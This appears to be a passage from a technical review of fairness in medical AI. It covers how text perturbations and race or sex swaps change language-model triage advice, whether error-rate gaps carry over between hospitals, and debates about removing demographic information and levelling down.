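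Language models can change their advice when they receive the same text twice. The researchers therefore measured how often advice changed between repeated runs of the original text and subtracted that rate from the rate for perturbed text. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged across models and datasets.

| Change to the text | Advice on self-management changed | Wrongly switched to self-management | Wrongly stopped advising a visit |
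|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Patient's sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces or line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

Changes in tone had the largest effect on consistency, but even with lowercase text, models stopped recommending some care that clinicians thought necessary. The error columns count only these wrongly withdrawn recommendations, not advice that changed from wrong to right, so they don't show the net change in TPR. Overall accuracy on these questions did not change, which suggests that improvements offset much of the harm.

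Gourabathina and colleagues report that extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women, the only figure in the text that compares women with men. This could mean 7 percentage points or a relative increase of 7%. Wrong self-management advice rose by 3.1 points on average, so with equal numbers of women and men, a 7-point difference would mean that essentially all of the harm fell on women. A relative difference of 7% would mean rises of about 3.2 points for women and 3.0 for men.

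The direction of the gap between women and men was more consistent. Under most of the changes, models wrongly stopped advising women to visit a clinician more often than men. Advice on self-management changed more often for men, but models wrongly told a larger share of women to stay at home. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed gender from the text and grouped patients by the sex the model guessed.

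The altered texts may not have been as neutral as intended. The published example of extra spaces contains the stray word "male" twice in a message from a female patient. In the example with gender removed, her record still has a gender field, which now reads "male". The stray words in the spacing example could be a typesetting error, but if the models received them, the spacing test also changed the patient's apparent sex. The 7% figure comes from that test.

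In a second experiment, the researchers simulated conversations using 1,333 exam and dermatology cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, whether the model read a written case, a conversation or a conversation summary. Where accuracy already differed between women and men, the gap tended to persist, although swapping or removing the patient's gender reduced it.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared the same families of models with 36 medical students. The dataset contains 800 texts with changes in gender, tone or format, and three students answered the same three questions about each text. The researchers concluded that changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They did not report separate results for female and male patients, and they could not calculate TPRs or FPRs because they did not treat the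 students' answers as correct.

Its measure of stability, mutual information, also favours the students. Mutual information captures how well an answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. It is necessarily low when a respondent nearly always gives the same answer, and the models almost never recommended self-management. A model that answers "no" in 99% of cases and never changes an answer has a mutual information of 0.056. A student who answers "yes" in half of them and changes one answer in five looks more stable, with 0.193.

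A simpler count of changed answers reversed the ranking for format. When given an AI-generated conversation or summary instead of the original case, students changed their advice about 20 percentage points more often than the models did. With summaries, students recommended self-management over 30% more often. An audit of the model alone would not detect a gap caused by summaries that mislead doctors.

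### Changing only the stated race or sex

Swapping a patient's sex changed the models' self-management advice about as often as typos did. A changed answer after a swap is therefore weak evidence that a model reacts to sex, since any small edit might have changed the answer. Random instability should push answers in both directions, so a consistent shift in one direction is stronger evidence.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Teams of five copies of the same language model discussed each case and chose one of five triage levels, which indicate how urgently the patient needs care. The study tested five models with four ways of organising the discussion, and ran each combination three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black versions of the cases as more urgent on average than the White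 versions. The other three runs showed no difference.

The individual models already showed the same tendency. Changing the race altered their triage in 6% to 11% of readings. Of Llama's changes, 99 gave more urgent care to the Black version and 11 to the White version. The 60 runs reuse the same cases and models, so they are not independent, but a split of 99 to 11 is hard to attribute to random instability.

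The average difference was small, 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. If each change moves a patient by one level, a difference of 0.07 is a net change for 7 patients in 100. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the models' errors were nearly the same size for both races. Triaging one group as more urgent would resemble raising its scores, with fewer missed emergencies and more false alarms.

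Telling the team to be fair, or deleting race from the text before the final decision, changed the gap by at most about 0.02. By then, the numbers the five copies had passed on already reflected the patient's race. Removing race from the start closed the gap by design, because it made every version of a case identical.

That remedy would not fix the pulse oximeter problem, because the deterioration model in the earlier example never receives the patient's race. The model would pass a swap test while still missing 8 more of every 100 sick patients in the affected group. An auditor could combine a swap test with a stress test by adding the same typos to the Black and White versions of each case. If the typos lowered triage urgency by 0.10 of a level in one version and 0.02 in the other, the difference of 0.08 would be the additional effect of the typos due to the race label.

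## Whether gaps carry over to a new hospital

A stress test changes only the input, but at a new hospital the patients, equipment and diagnostic criteria may all differ from those in the developer's audit. Some of these differences usually change a group's TPR or FPR, while others cannot.

### When a gap has to stay the same

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, state a condition that guarantees the same equalized-odds gap in two places. Among patients with the same true label and in the same group, the model's inputs must have the same distribution at both hospitals:

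P(input | true label, group, old hospital) = P(input | true label, group, new hospital)

This follows from the definitions of the error rates. A frozen model with a fixed threshold flags some inputs and not others, so a group's TPR is the combined probability of the flagged inputs among its sick patients:

TPR in group g = Σ P(input | sick, group g), summed over every input that the model flags

The FPR has the same formula with "healthy" in place of "sick". Neither formula includes the group's disease prevalence or its share of all patients. This is why group B's TPR stayed at 69% when its prevalence doubled in the earlier example.

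Noise changes the probabilities in the sum. The model now misses some sick patients whose clean X-rays it would have flagged, or flags some whose clean X-rays it would have missed. A new scanner has a similar effect. The gap then stays the same only if both groups' rates change by the same amount, which would be a coincidence. Keeping the probabilities the same is sufficient to preserve the gap, but not necessary. If the new scanner changes only something the model ignores, such as text printed in the corner of the image, every flag stays the same.

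The table shows what happens when only one thing differs between the hospitals.

| Difference at the new hospital | TPR and FPR in each group | Share of each group flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups | Same | Same |
| Prevalence of disease within groups | Same | Usually changes |
| Severity of disease within groups | TPR usually changes | Usually changes |
| Scanner, noise or missing data | Usually change | Usually changes |
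| Criteria for labelling a patient as sick | Usually change | Same |

In practice, a change in prevalence alone is hard to find. Suppose the model detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in group B, and 70% of the group's sick patients have mild disease. The TPR is then 69%. At a hospital where only 40% have mild disease, it is 78%, and the gap with group A falls from 15 points to 6, even though the images are equally clear and the model detects mild and severe cases at the same rates as before. A broad age band can hide the same kind of difference, because patients aged 60 to 80 may be mostly in their sixties at one hospital and in their seventies at another.

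The result also requires a fixed threshold, because a hospital that chooses a new one to suit its own prevalence will change both error rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows which standard fairness criteria still hold when prevalence changes within groups. It also proposes estimating the new prevalence in each group before choosing thresholds.

### When only the mix of groups changes

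A new mix of groups can change a hospital's overall TPR even though it doesn't change the TPR of any group. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) therefore defines a model as fair if its overall rates stay stable when the mix of groups changes.

For equal opportunity, they vary the share π of sick patients who belong to one group and keep the distribution of inputs within each group and label fixed. With the X-ray model's rates, and π as group B's share, this gives

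overall TPR = 0.84 + π × (0.69 − 0.84) = 0.84 − 0.15π

If the two groups have different TPRs, the overall TPR changes with group B's share of the sick patients, and the size of the slope is the gap between the two groups' TPRs. In the original example, group B makes up a third of the sick patients and the overall TPR is 79%. At a hospital where group B makes up two thirds, the overall TPR is 74%. Staff who monitored only the overall TPR might blame the scanner for the 5-point drop, even though neither group's TPR had changed.

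Taturyan and colleagues also relate changes in the inputs themselves to individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar outputs. A model meets this requirement with constant L if and only if moving any person's input by a distance of at most ρ changes the output by at most L × ρ. This limits how much a small corruption can change any one patient's score, but the error-rate gap between groups can still change, since even a uniform fall in scores can widen it.

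The researchers also developed a training method that keeps the overall rate close to a chosen target for any mix of groups. They trained models to predict income from Californian survey data and tested them on data from 11 other states with different racial compositions. Of the methods compared, theirs stayed closest to the target, but its rate still varied somewhat between states, which differ in more than their racial mix. The method has not yet been tested on medical data, and its guarantee does not cover a new scanner, which could change both groups' TPRs and therefore the slope.

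### Limits on how far a gap can move

If the invariance condition fails, it may still be possible to limit how large the gap could be at the new hospital. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive worst-case limits for two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, patients with the same inputs in the same group have the same risk at both hospitals, but some inputs become more common. For example, the new hospital may have older patients, with the risk at each age unchanged. Under label shift, prevalence changes, but within each group, sick patients have the same mix of inputs as before, and so do healthy patients.

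Their covariate-shift bound for demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of patients flagged, is

new difference ≤ old difference + Σ √(β × (1 − β) × Var(ω)), summed over the two groups

Here β is the share of the group that the model flags at the old hospital. The weight ω of an input is its frequency in that group at the new hospital divided by its frequency at the old one. Var(ω) is the variance of these weights across the group's patients at the old hospital. If these frequencies are the same at both hospitals, every weight is 1, the variance is 0 and the difference cannot grow.

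The square root comes from a limit on covariance. Let the flag equal 1 for flagged patients and 0 for the rest. The share flagged at the new hospital is then the average of ω times the flag over the old hospital's patients. Because the weights average 1, the change in the share equals the covariance between the weight and the flag. This covariance cannot exceed, in size, the product of their standard deviations. If the old hospital flags a share β of patients, the flag's variance is β(1 − β), which is largest when β is one half. The limit is therefore loosest for groups in which the model flags about half the patients.

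The same argument works for TPR if the weights compare only sick patients. Suppose these weights have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, so that a typical input is about 20% more or less common than before. The X-ray model's TPR could then change by up to 7.3 points in group A and 9.2 points in group B. The gap, originally 15 points, could be anywhere from −2 to +32. This range is wide because the calculation allows the two TPRs to move in opposite directions, whereas a real shift often moves them together.

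Chen and colleagues bound the TPR gap in a different way. They first find the lowest and highest TPR that each group could have after a covariate shift of a given size, then take the largest difference that these ranges allow. If group A's TPR must lie between 0.80 and 0.88 and group B's between 0.60 and 0.75, the gap cannot exceed 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28. The difficult step is finding the ranges.

Under label shift, TPR and FPR do not change, so Chen and colleagues need a bound only for demographic parity, the difference in how often the model flags each group. A change in a group's prevalence can widen this difference by at most the size of the change multiplied by the group's TPR minus its FPR. The X-ray model flags 29.6% of group A and 26.6% of group B, a difference of 3.0 points. In group B, TPR minus FPR is 53 points, so if prevalence there could change by up to 10 points, the limit is 3.0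 + 0.10 × 53 = 8.3 points. The difference reaches this limit if prevalence in group B falls from 20% to 10%, while the TPR gap stays at 15 points.

The researchers compared their bounds with real changes in about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Differences between states roughly resembled covariate shift, and changes between 2014 and 2018 roughly resembled label shift. For differences between states, the equalized-odds bounds were above the actual disparity, as upper bounds should be, and were tighter for more accurate models. The demographic-parity bounds were useful only at some thresholds. For changes over time, the demographic-parity bound was higher than the actual disparity but of the same order of magnitude.

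Image corruption usually fits neither covariate shift nor label shift. A hazy patch on an X-ray may mean fluid in the lungs at a hospital with a good scanner but nothing at one with a noisy scanner. The same image then carries a different risk, which rules out covariate shift. Sick patients' images look different at the two hospitals, which rules out label shift. A new scanner may also produce images unlike any at the old hospital, and computing the weight for such an image would require dividing by zero. Chen and colleagues warn that even a hospital with both kinds of shift could not simply combine the two bounds without knowing more about the distributions in between.

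### Testing which part of the data has changed

Schrouff and colleagues developed a statistical test to identify which kinds of shift have occurred. It starts with a diagram of causes. For a model that diagnoses skin conditions, they drew arrows from age and sex to the condition, and from all three to the photograph. The test then checks whether each variable differs between the two sites after accounting for its direct causes.

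To do this, the researchers train a classifier to predict each patient's site from the causes alone. They use its output to weight the patients so that the causes have the same distribution at both sites. They then compare the variable's weighted averages at the two sites and repeat the comparison on resampled data. A photograph has too many pixels to compare directly, so they first reduce it to the output of a model trained at the original site.

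The weighting matters because a difference in one variable can create an apparent difference in another. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones at both hospitals, but older patients make up 20% of patients at the first and 40% at the second. The raw prevalence is then 14% at the first and 18% at the second. If younger and older patients receive equal total weight, the prevalence is 20% at both, so the hospitals differ only in age.

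For photographs, the direct causes are the true label and the patient's age and sex, so this part of the procedure directly tests the invariance condition. A significant difference indicates that the condition fails, but the test can miss a failure because it compares only averages of a summary and may include too few patients. When Schrouff and colleagues compared random halves of the same data, the test gave false positives at about the intended rate of 5%, though results varied more in small samples. It also detected a shift they had created by removing some younger patients with one medical condition.

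They applied the test to a skin model trained on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service. The model chose among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. On American test cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the maximum gap was 12.86 points.

The Colombian and American data differed in patient demographics, diagnoses and photographs. The median age was 44 in the Colombian data and 40 in the American data. After the researchers accounted for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The photographs differed between the two datasets even for patients with the same condition, age group and sex. For older women with one common benign growth, for example, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data, although this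 comparison involved only 61 American and 18 Colombian cases.

The large increase is in the gap in top-3 accuracy, not in TPR. Top-3 accuracy counts a case as correct if the true condition is among the model's three most likely diagnoses. It is averaged over all cases, so it depends on which conditions are common. Among women over 65, the Colombian data had relatively more actinic keratosis and less eczema and psoriasis. If the model is worse at recognising actinic keratosis, its accuracy for older women would fall even if the photographs were otherwise alike. The result shows that an apparently fair model can become much less fair elsewhere, but not how much of the change came from the images.

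### A gap that stays the same size but changes direction

In a second application, Schrouff and colleagues moved a model between wards of one Boston hospital. The model used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it on patients from the two cardiac units.

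The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both the general and the cardiac units, and the equalized-odds gap was also similar. But patients aged 45 to 64 were under-served in the general units and over-served in the cardiac ones, so an auditor who compared only the largest gaps would have wrongly concluded that fairness had carried over. The gap between women and men also grew, from 1 to 2.7 points.

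The patients differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. After adjustment for these differences, the test showed no significant change in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. The researchers think the reason for admission, which was neither recorded nor given to the model, caused most of the differences.

The reversal probably also explains why a correction failed in the cardiac units. The researchers adjusted the model's predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units, which reduced the equalized-odds gap there almost to zero and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. But in the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. An adjustment that helped patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units would have added to the advantage they already had in the cardiac units.

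Schrouff and colleagues had predicted on theoretical grounds that the correction might not transfer. A correction made at the original site is guaranteed to hold elsewhere mainly when only the demographic mix changes, and in that case the original gap would have carried over too. They recommend collecting some data early from the places where a hospital plans to use the model, so developers can test for shifts before choosing a remedy.

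### Accuracy transfers more reliably than fairness

Yang and colleagues studied the same problem with many more models. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston X-ray collection, one for each combination of four findings, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They then tested them on a combined set of X-rays from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. They measured the gap between groups in FPR for "No Finding", which is the share of sick patients whom the model declares healthy, and the gap in the rate of missed disease for the other findings.

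Several methods for reducing unfairness worked well on the Boston data. With ordinary training, models for detecting an enlarged heart had rates of missed disease that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some of the methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

This success did not reliably carry over to the other collections. For each of the 16 combinations of finding and grouping, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between results in Boston and results elsewhere. For AUC, the correlation was high in every combination. For fairness, it was highest, at 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but it was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three. Where the correlation is negative, choosing the fairest model in Boston tends to produce a less fair model elsewhere.

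The negative correlations are less certain than the overall inconsistency. The one that Yang and colleagues highlight was −0.50 with a p-value of 0.0044, and a strict correction for testing 16 combinations would require a p-value below 0.0031. Even if all five true correlations were close to zero, a good fairness result in Boston would still have been a poor guide to fairness at other hospitals for those five combinations.

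A gap can also appear at a new hospital, as it did for another model, which was trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. For "No Finding", the difference in FPR (women minus men) was −0.1 points on CheXpert, which was not significant, and 3.2 points on MIMIC-CXR. The FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so for every 1,000 sick patients of each sex, the model wrongly declared about 39 more women and 8 more men healthy. By the accounting identity, these changes explain the new gap, apart from rounding. An audit at the original hospital could not have found this problem, because the FPRs for women and men were almost equal there.

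The comparison does not show which change harmed women more. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between the collections in prevalence and in images, both overall and within groups. But they did not compare images among patients with the same group and label, which is necessary to determine whether equalized odds must carry over. Images within a group would differ even if only the prevalence had changed, because images of sick and healthy patients look different.

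Another of their checks suggests that prevalence does not fully explain the gaps. They resampled the test data so that every combination of age and race had the same number of patients and the same prevalence. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. Equalizing prevalence alone should not change a TPR or FPR at a fixed threshold, so the gaps that shrank may have reflected age differences between race groups, which the resampling also removed.

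The threshold could also affect the results. Yang and colleagues chose it to maximise the F1 score separately for each dataset. If they did this for the external collections too, the new threshold would have offset any shift that changed every score by the same amount. A hospital that kept the original threshold could then see larger changes in the gap than those in the study.

### Does less demographic information make a model fairer elsewhere?

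If a model's fairness in one hospital poorly predicts its fairness in another, developers need another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues propose choosing one that encodes little information about patients' demographics. They measured this information, much as Sutariya and Petersen did, by how well a new final layer could predict age, sex or race from each disease model's internal features.

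On the Boston data, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age with "No Finding" and 0.59 for sex with collapsed lung. The researchers then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the Boston data, considering only models with satisfactory overall AUC. They judged each chosen model by how far its gap at another site exceeded the smallest gap any of the models had there. Across 42 combinations of site, finding and grouping, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the fairest model in Boston.

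Of the training methods compared, DANN was the best on average. In DANN, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the disease model's features, while the disease model is trained to make that prediction fail. This result supports the idea that models use demographic information as a shortcut, relying on links between group and disease that hold at one hospital but not another.

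The reported p-values make this evidence look stronger than it is. The p-value for the comparison between the two selection rules was about 10⁻⁹³. Yang and colleagues' test cannot produce a value that small from 42 results per rule, so they must have counted their 1,000 random resamples of those results as separate data. The 42 combinations also share models and patients, so even they are not independent. The average difference may well be real, but the p-value is not a useful measure of how likely that difference is to recur at another hospital.

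An earlier benchmark, *MEDFAIR* (2022), trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets to compare ordinary training with ten alternatives, several of which remove demographic information. None of the alternatives was significantly better, either on data from the same source as the training data or on an unseen dataset. However, the tests on unseen data used only two pairs of datasets, and one pair was two small collections of brain scans. The benchmark also measured fairness mainly by differences in AUC between groups, which can miss a shift in one group's scores.

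Two studies from late 2026 partly support Yang and colleagues. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) trained simple classifiers on features from frozen image models, then removed the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could detect. This reduced age gaps in underdiagnosis on CheXpert, but the training and test patients came from the same collection. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reduced the dependence of a model's features on demographics during training. The mean equalized-odds gap fell substantially, from 15.41% to 10.86%, and average AUC dropped slightly. However, the mean gap does not show how the gap would change between hospitals.

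Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no consistent link between demographic information and gaps. They froze the weights of Rad-DINO, a general-purpose chest X-ray model, and adapted it in six ways to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR. The adaptations differed in the design of the added layers or in which of Rad-DINO's internal layers supplied the features.

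Four of the six versions used attention pooling but drew on different internal layers. Of these four, the version that used only early layers encoded race most weakly, with an AUC of 0.880 for identifying Black patients, compared with 0.951 for the version that used only late layers. But the early-layer version had the largest differences in performance between groups. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers should measure fairness directly for each task instead of inferring it from how much demographic information a model encodes.

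That advice is sensible, but the experiment does not refute Yang and colleagues' claim. Six versions of one model are too few to rule out a general correlation, and even the early-layer version encoded race strongly. Gupta and colleagues also measured only AUC, so they could have missed a shortcut that shifts all of one group's scores together and changes its TPR and FPR. They tested every version at the hospital that supplied the training data.

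Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, make a more fundamental objection. They argue that removing all demographic information can create new bias when disease is more common in one group. If a model's features have the same distribution in both groups, it must flag the same share of each. Suppose that 20% of one group and 40% of the other are sick, and that both groups have the same TPR and FPR. The shares flagged are then

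0.2 × TPR + 0.8 × FPR in the first group

0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × FPR in the second group

These are equal only if the TPR equals the FPR, but then the model would be useless because it would flag sick and healthy patients equally often. So if the groups have identical features, a useful model must have different error rates in them.

Parikh and colleagues distinguish this from matching the groups' features separately among sick patients and among healthy patients. A model with features matched separately has equal TPRs and FPRs across groups, and can still flag more people in the group with more disease. However, its scores generally cannot be calibrated within each group, and if one group has milder disease, the matching hides that difference.

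They tested both approaches on five sets of non-medical records and two CheXpert tasks. To exaggerate the differences in prevalence, they removed half the positive cases from one group (women in CheXpert). The table shows the most striking non-medical result and both X-ray results.

| Data | Features matched between groups | AUC for the task | AUC for the group | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
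|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | No | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| | Separately for each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | No | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Separately for each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | No | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
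| | Overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Separately for each label | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the Dutch census data, matching the features overall removed nearly all information about the group and increased the equalized-odds gap sixfold. The gap also grew in three of the other four non-medical datasets. On X-rays, overall matching roughly halved the gap but worsened calibration. Matching the features separately for each label gave the smallest gap in all three cases.

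The X-ray results fit Yang and colleagues' findings better than the paper's title suggests. Parikh and colleagues attribute this to the methods not removing all the demographic information. After overall matching, a classifier could still identify patients' sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64. They accept that ordinary training can encode more demographic information than a task needs and that removing the excess can help, but they object to removing all demographic information. Yang and colleagues also caution against removing demographic information that is causally connected to disease.

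Parikh and colleagues tested a population change only by altering the prevalence in one group. With features matched separately for each label, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03. But the invariance condition guarantees that any frozen model's gap stays stable under this kind of change, apart from sampling error, whether or not its features match. The test therefore cannot show which approach would work better with a new scanner or with patients whose disease looks different.

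Yang and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence on that question because one of their six training methods, CDANN, resembles the approach that Parikh and colleagues prefer. CDANN is a version of DANN that takes the true label into account when it hides the patient's group. Across the 42 external comparisons, DANN still had the smallest average gap. But that average covers very different sites and findings, so it may not predict which method is better for a particular hospital, especially one where prevalence differs sharply between groups.

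## Separating a change in fairness from a loss of accuracy

A model can become less fair without becoming less accurate, and a loss of accuracy can look like a gain in fairness, so neither the TPR gap nor AUC can replace the other. In the example with normally distributed scores, lowering every score by 1 widened the TPR gap without changing either AUC, while doubling the spread narrowed the gap but lowered both AUCs.

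Some developers have still judged fairness by AUC. Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*, trained a "teacher" network for each demographic group and then a single "student" network to imitate all the teachers. On photographs of skin lesions, they compared the student with four other methods by overall AUC and by the difference in AUC between women and men. They also reported each group's AUC, which would expose a method that equalised the groups by ranking everyone badly. But the model in the earlier example would look perfectly fair to groups A and C if judged by AUC, because both have an AUC of 0.921, even though their TPRs differ by 15 points.

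Kurian and colleagues designed a training penalty for this problem. At each training step, their method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then penalises the network for failing to separate those patients from patients with the opposite diagnosis. On MIMIC-CXR, the penalty halved their ratio-based measure of unequal error rates, from 0.254 to 0.127 on average across age, race and sex. AUC fell by only 0.007, from 0.749, so the improvement would not have been visible in overall AUC.

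Their claim that over-diagnosed and under-diagnosed groups can have similar AUCs is based on earlier X-ray studies, including the one by Glocker and colleagues. They report ratios between groups rather than each group's TPR and FPR, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better results in the worst-served groups.

### Small gaps in weak models

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write chest X-ray reports, and some of the weakest models had the smallest gaps between groups. The table shows their results on MIMIC-CXR for GREEN, a score based on the number of clinically significant errors in a report, where higher is better. Each gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's.

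| Model | Overall score | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 22.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had the smallest gaps for race and age, but its overall score was less than half of FairLLaVA's. The overall score must lie between the best and worst groups' scores, so neither can differ from it by more than the gap between them. Qwen's score for its best racial group was therefore at most 18.0, and FairLLaVA's score for its worst was at least 24.3. FairLLaVA produced better reports for patients of every race, despite its much larger race gap.

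A weak model does not always have small gaps between groups. The adversarially trained model, which learned to hide patients' demographics from a second network, had the lowest overall score and still had an age gap of 11.3. FairLLaVA, which also suppresses demographic information, had a smaller age gap than LLaVA-Rad but a larger race gap.

Because a uniformly poor model can look fair, Bhosale and colleagues divide the overall score by one plus the gap. For race, the weak model, Qwen, still comes first with 5.6, ahead of LLaVA-Rad with 4.0 and FairLLaVA with 3.1. Bhosale and colleagues call such results an artefact of poor performance combined with small gaps. The ranking also changes if the same scores are written as fractions of 1 instead of percentages. LLaVA-Rad then comes first with 0.33, followed by FairLLaVA with 0.31 and Qwen with 0.16. Any formula that combines accuracy and equality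 has to weigh one against the other, and in this one the weighting depends on the units.

### Levelling down and its critics

A gap narrows through levelling down when the better-served group gets worse results and the worse-served group gains nothing. By the accounting identity, levelling down has occurred for TPR if the gap has shrunk and neither group's TPR has risen. Doubling the spread was therefore levelling down, but raising every score by 1 was not, even though it caused more false alarms.

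A developer can also level down on purpose, to make the X-ray model satisfy equalized odds. No threshold can give group B both of group A's rates, because group B's sick and healthy patients have more similar scores. Lowering group B's threshold from 1 to 0.5, for example, would raise its TPR to 0.841, the same as group A's. The model would find 15 more of group B's 100 sick patients, but it would also raise about 60 more false alarms among the 400 healthy ones, so the two groups' FPRs would differ.

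However, the developer can always make group A's results worse. The system could ignore the scores of a randomly chosen 22% of group A's patients and flag 15.9% of those patients at random. Group A's TPR would drop to 0.691 and its FPR would stay at 0.159, so the model would satisfy equalized odds exactly. But it would miss 30 more of group A's 200 sick patients, without finding any more in group B or reducing false alarms in either group.

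*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects that many fairness methods achieve equality in this way because researchers usually define fairness as a smaller gap with as little loss of accuracy as possible. It instead proposes minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach an acceptable level of performance. If the X-ray model had to find at least 80% of sick patients in each group, making group A's results worse would not help it pass, so the developer would have to improve detection in group B. A minimum TPR must be paired with a maximum FPR, since a model that flags everyone has a TPR of 100%.

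Writing from clinical practice, Alberola and colleagues also warn that a correction can shrink one gap while lowering sensitivity, adding false alerts or worsening calibration. In their audit workflow, they therefore don't call a model fair just because a gap has narrowed. The audit ends in one of four recommendations: go back to preparing the data, use the model only as a benchmark, test the correction on outside data, or consider a supervised clinical evaluation.

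Philosophers debated levelling down long before anyone applied it to algorithms, and the classic source is a lecture by Parfit (1991), *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must make the outcome better in one respect, even if doing so harms some people and benefits nobody. Many people find that absurd. Moderate egalitarians reply that levelling down always makes the outcome worse overall, because the harm outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) did not accept this reply, arguing that a moral theory can be implausible in what it counts as an improvement, even if its overall verdict is right. A moderate egalitarian would still have to say that missing 30 more patients in group A was good in one respect.

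The objection assumes that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Egalitarians can deny this, and *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that they can resist the objection. They can also treat parity as a duty instead of a good outcome. A hospital might owe every group equally reliable diagnosis, just as a court owes every defendant the same standard of proof. On this view, an equal but worse outcome need not be an improvement. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism don't fit neatly into either view, and that inequality can be bad in several ways. For instance, patients who learn that a model often misses disease in people like them may stop coming for screening.

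A more practical defence of the lottery is that follow-up appointments may be scarce. The lottery reduces the number of flags in group A by 30. If the hospital cannot follow up every flag, it could give those 30 appointments to group B, so the lottery would no longer harm one group without helping anyone. But the lottery takes the appointments from people who are sick, and the hospital could free the same number by raising group A's threshold slightly, which would also remove false alarms.

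These defences apply to deliberate choices, and the noise in a detector is not deliberate. Narrowing a gap through noise fulfils no duty to patients, and in the example it nearly doubles the number of false alarms, which add to the demand for appointments. An auditor running a stress test can therefore treat a gap that narrows through levelling down as a loss of accuracy.

### An audit in five steps

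To tell a displaced threshold from a loss of information, an auditor can add one measurement to an ordinary stress test.

1. Freeze the model, its image processing and its threshold.
2. Record the TPR, FPR and AUC of each group on the clean inputs, using labels and group assignments from the clean data.
3. Corrupt the same patients' inputs at several severities.
4. At each severity, record each group's new TPR, FPR and AUC and the signed change from the clean value.
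5. At each severity, find the single threshold for all patients that restores the original overall FPR, and record each group's TPR there.

The new threshold in step 5 is only a way to check whether the scores have lost information. If the TPRs return to their clean values, the scores can still identify the same number of sick patients with the same number of false alarms. If the TPRs stay low, the scores have lost some of the information needed to do this.

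In the normal-score example, an FPR of 0.159 requires a threshold one standard deviation above the healthy patients' mean score. The table gives the result for six corruptions.

| Corruption | TPR at the original threshold, A and B | FPR at the original threshold | Threshold that restores an FPR of 0.159 | TPR at that threshold, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841, 0.691 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.841, 0.691 |
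| All scores fall by 1 | 0.500, 0.309 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.841, 0.691 |
| All scores fall by 3 | 0.023, 0.006 | below 0.001 | −2 | 0.841, 0.691 |
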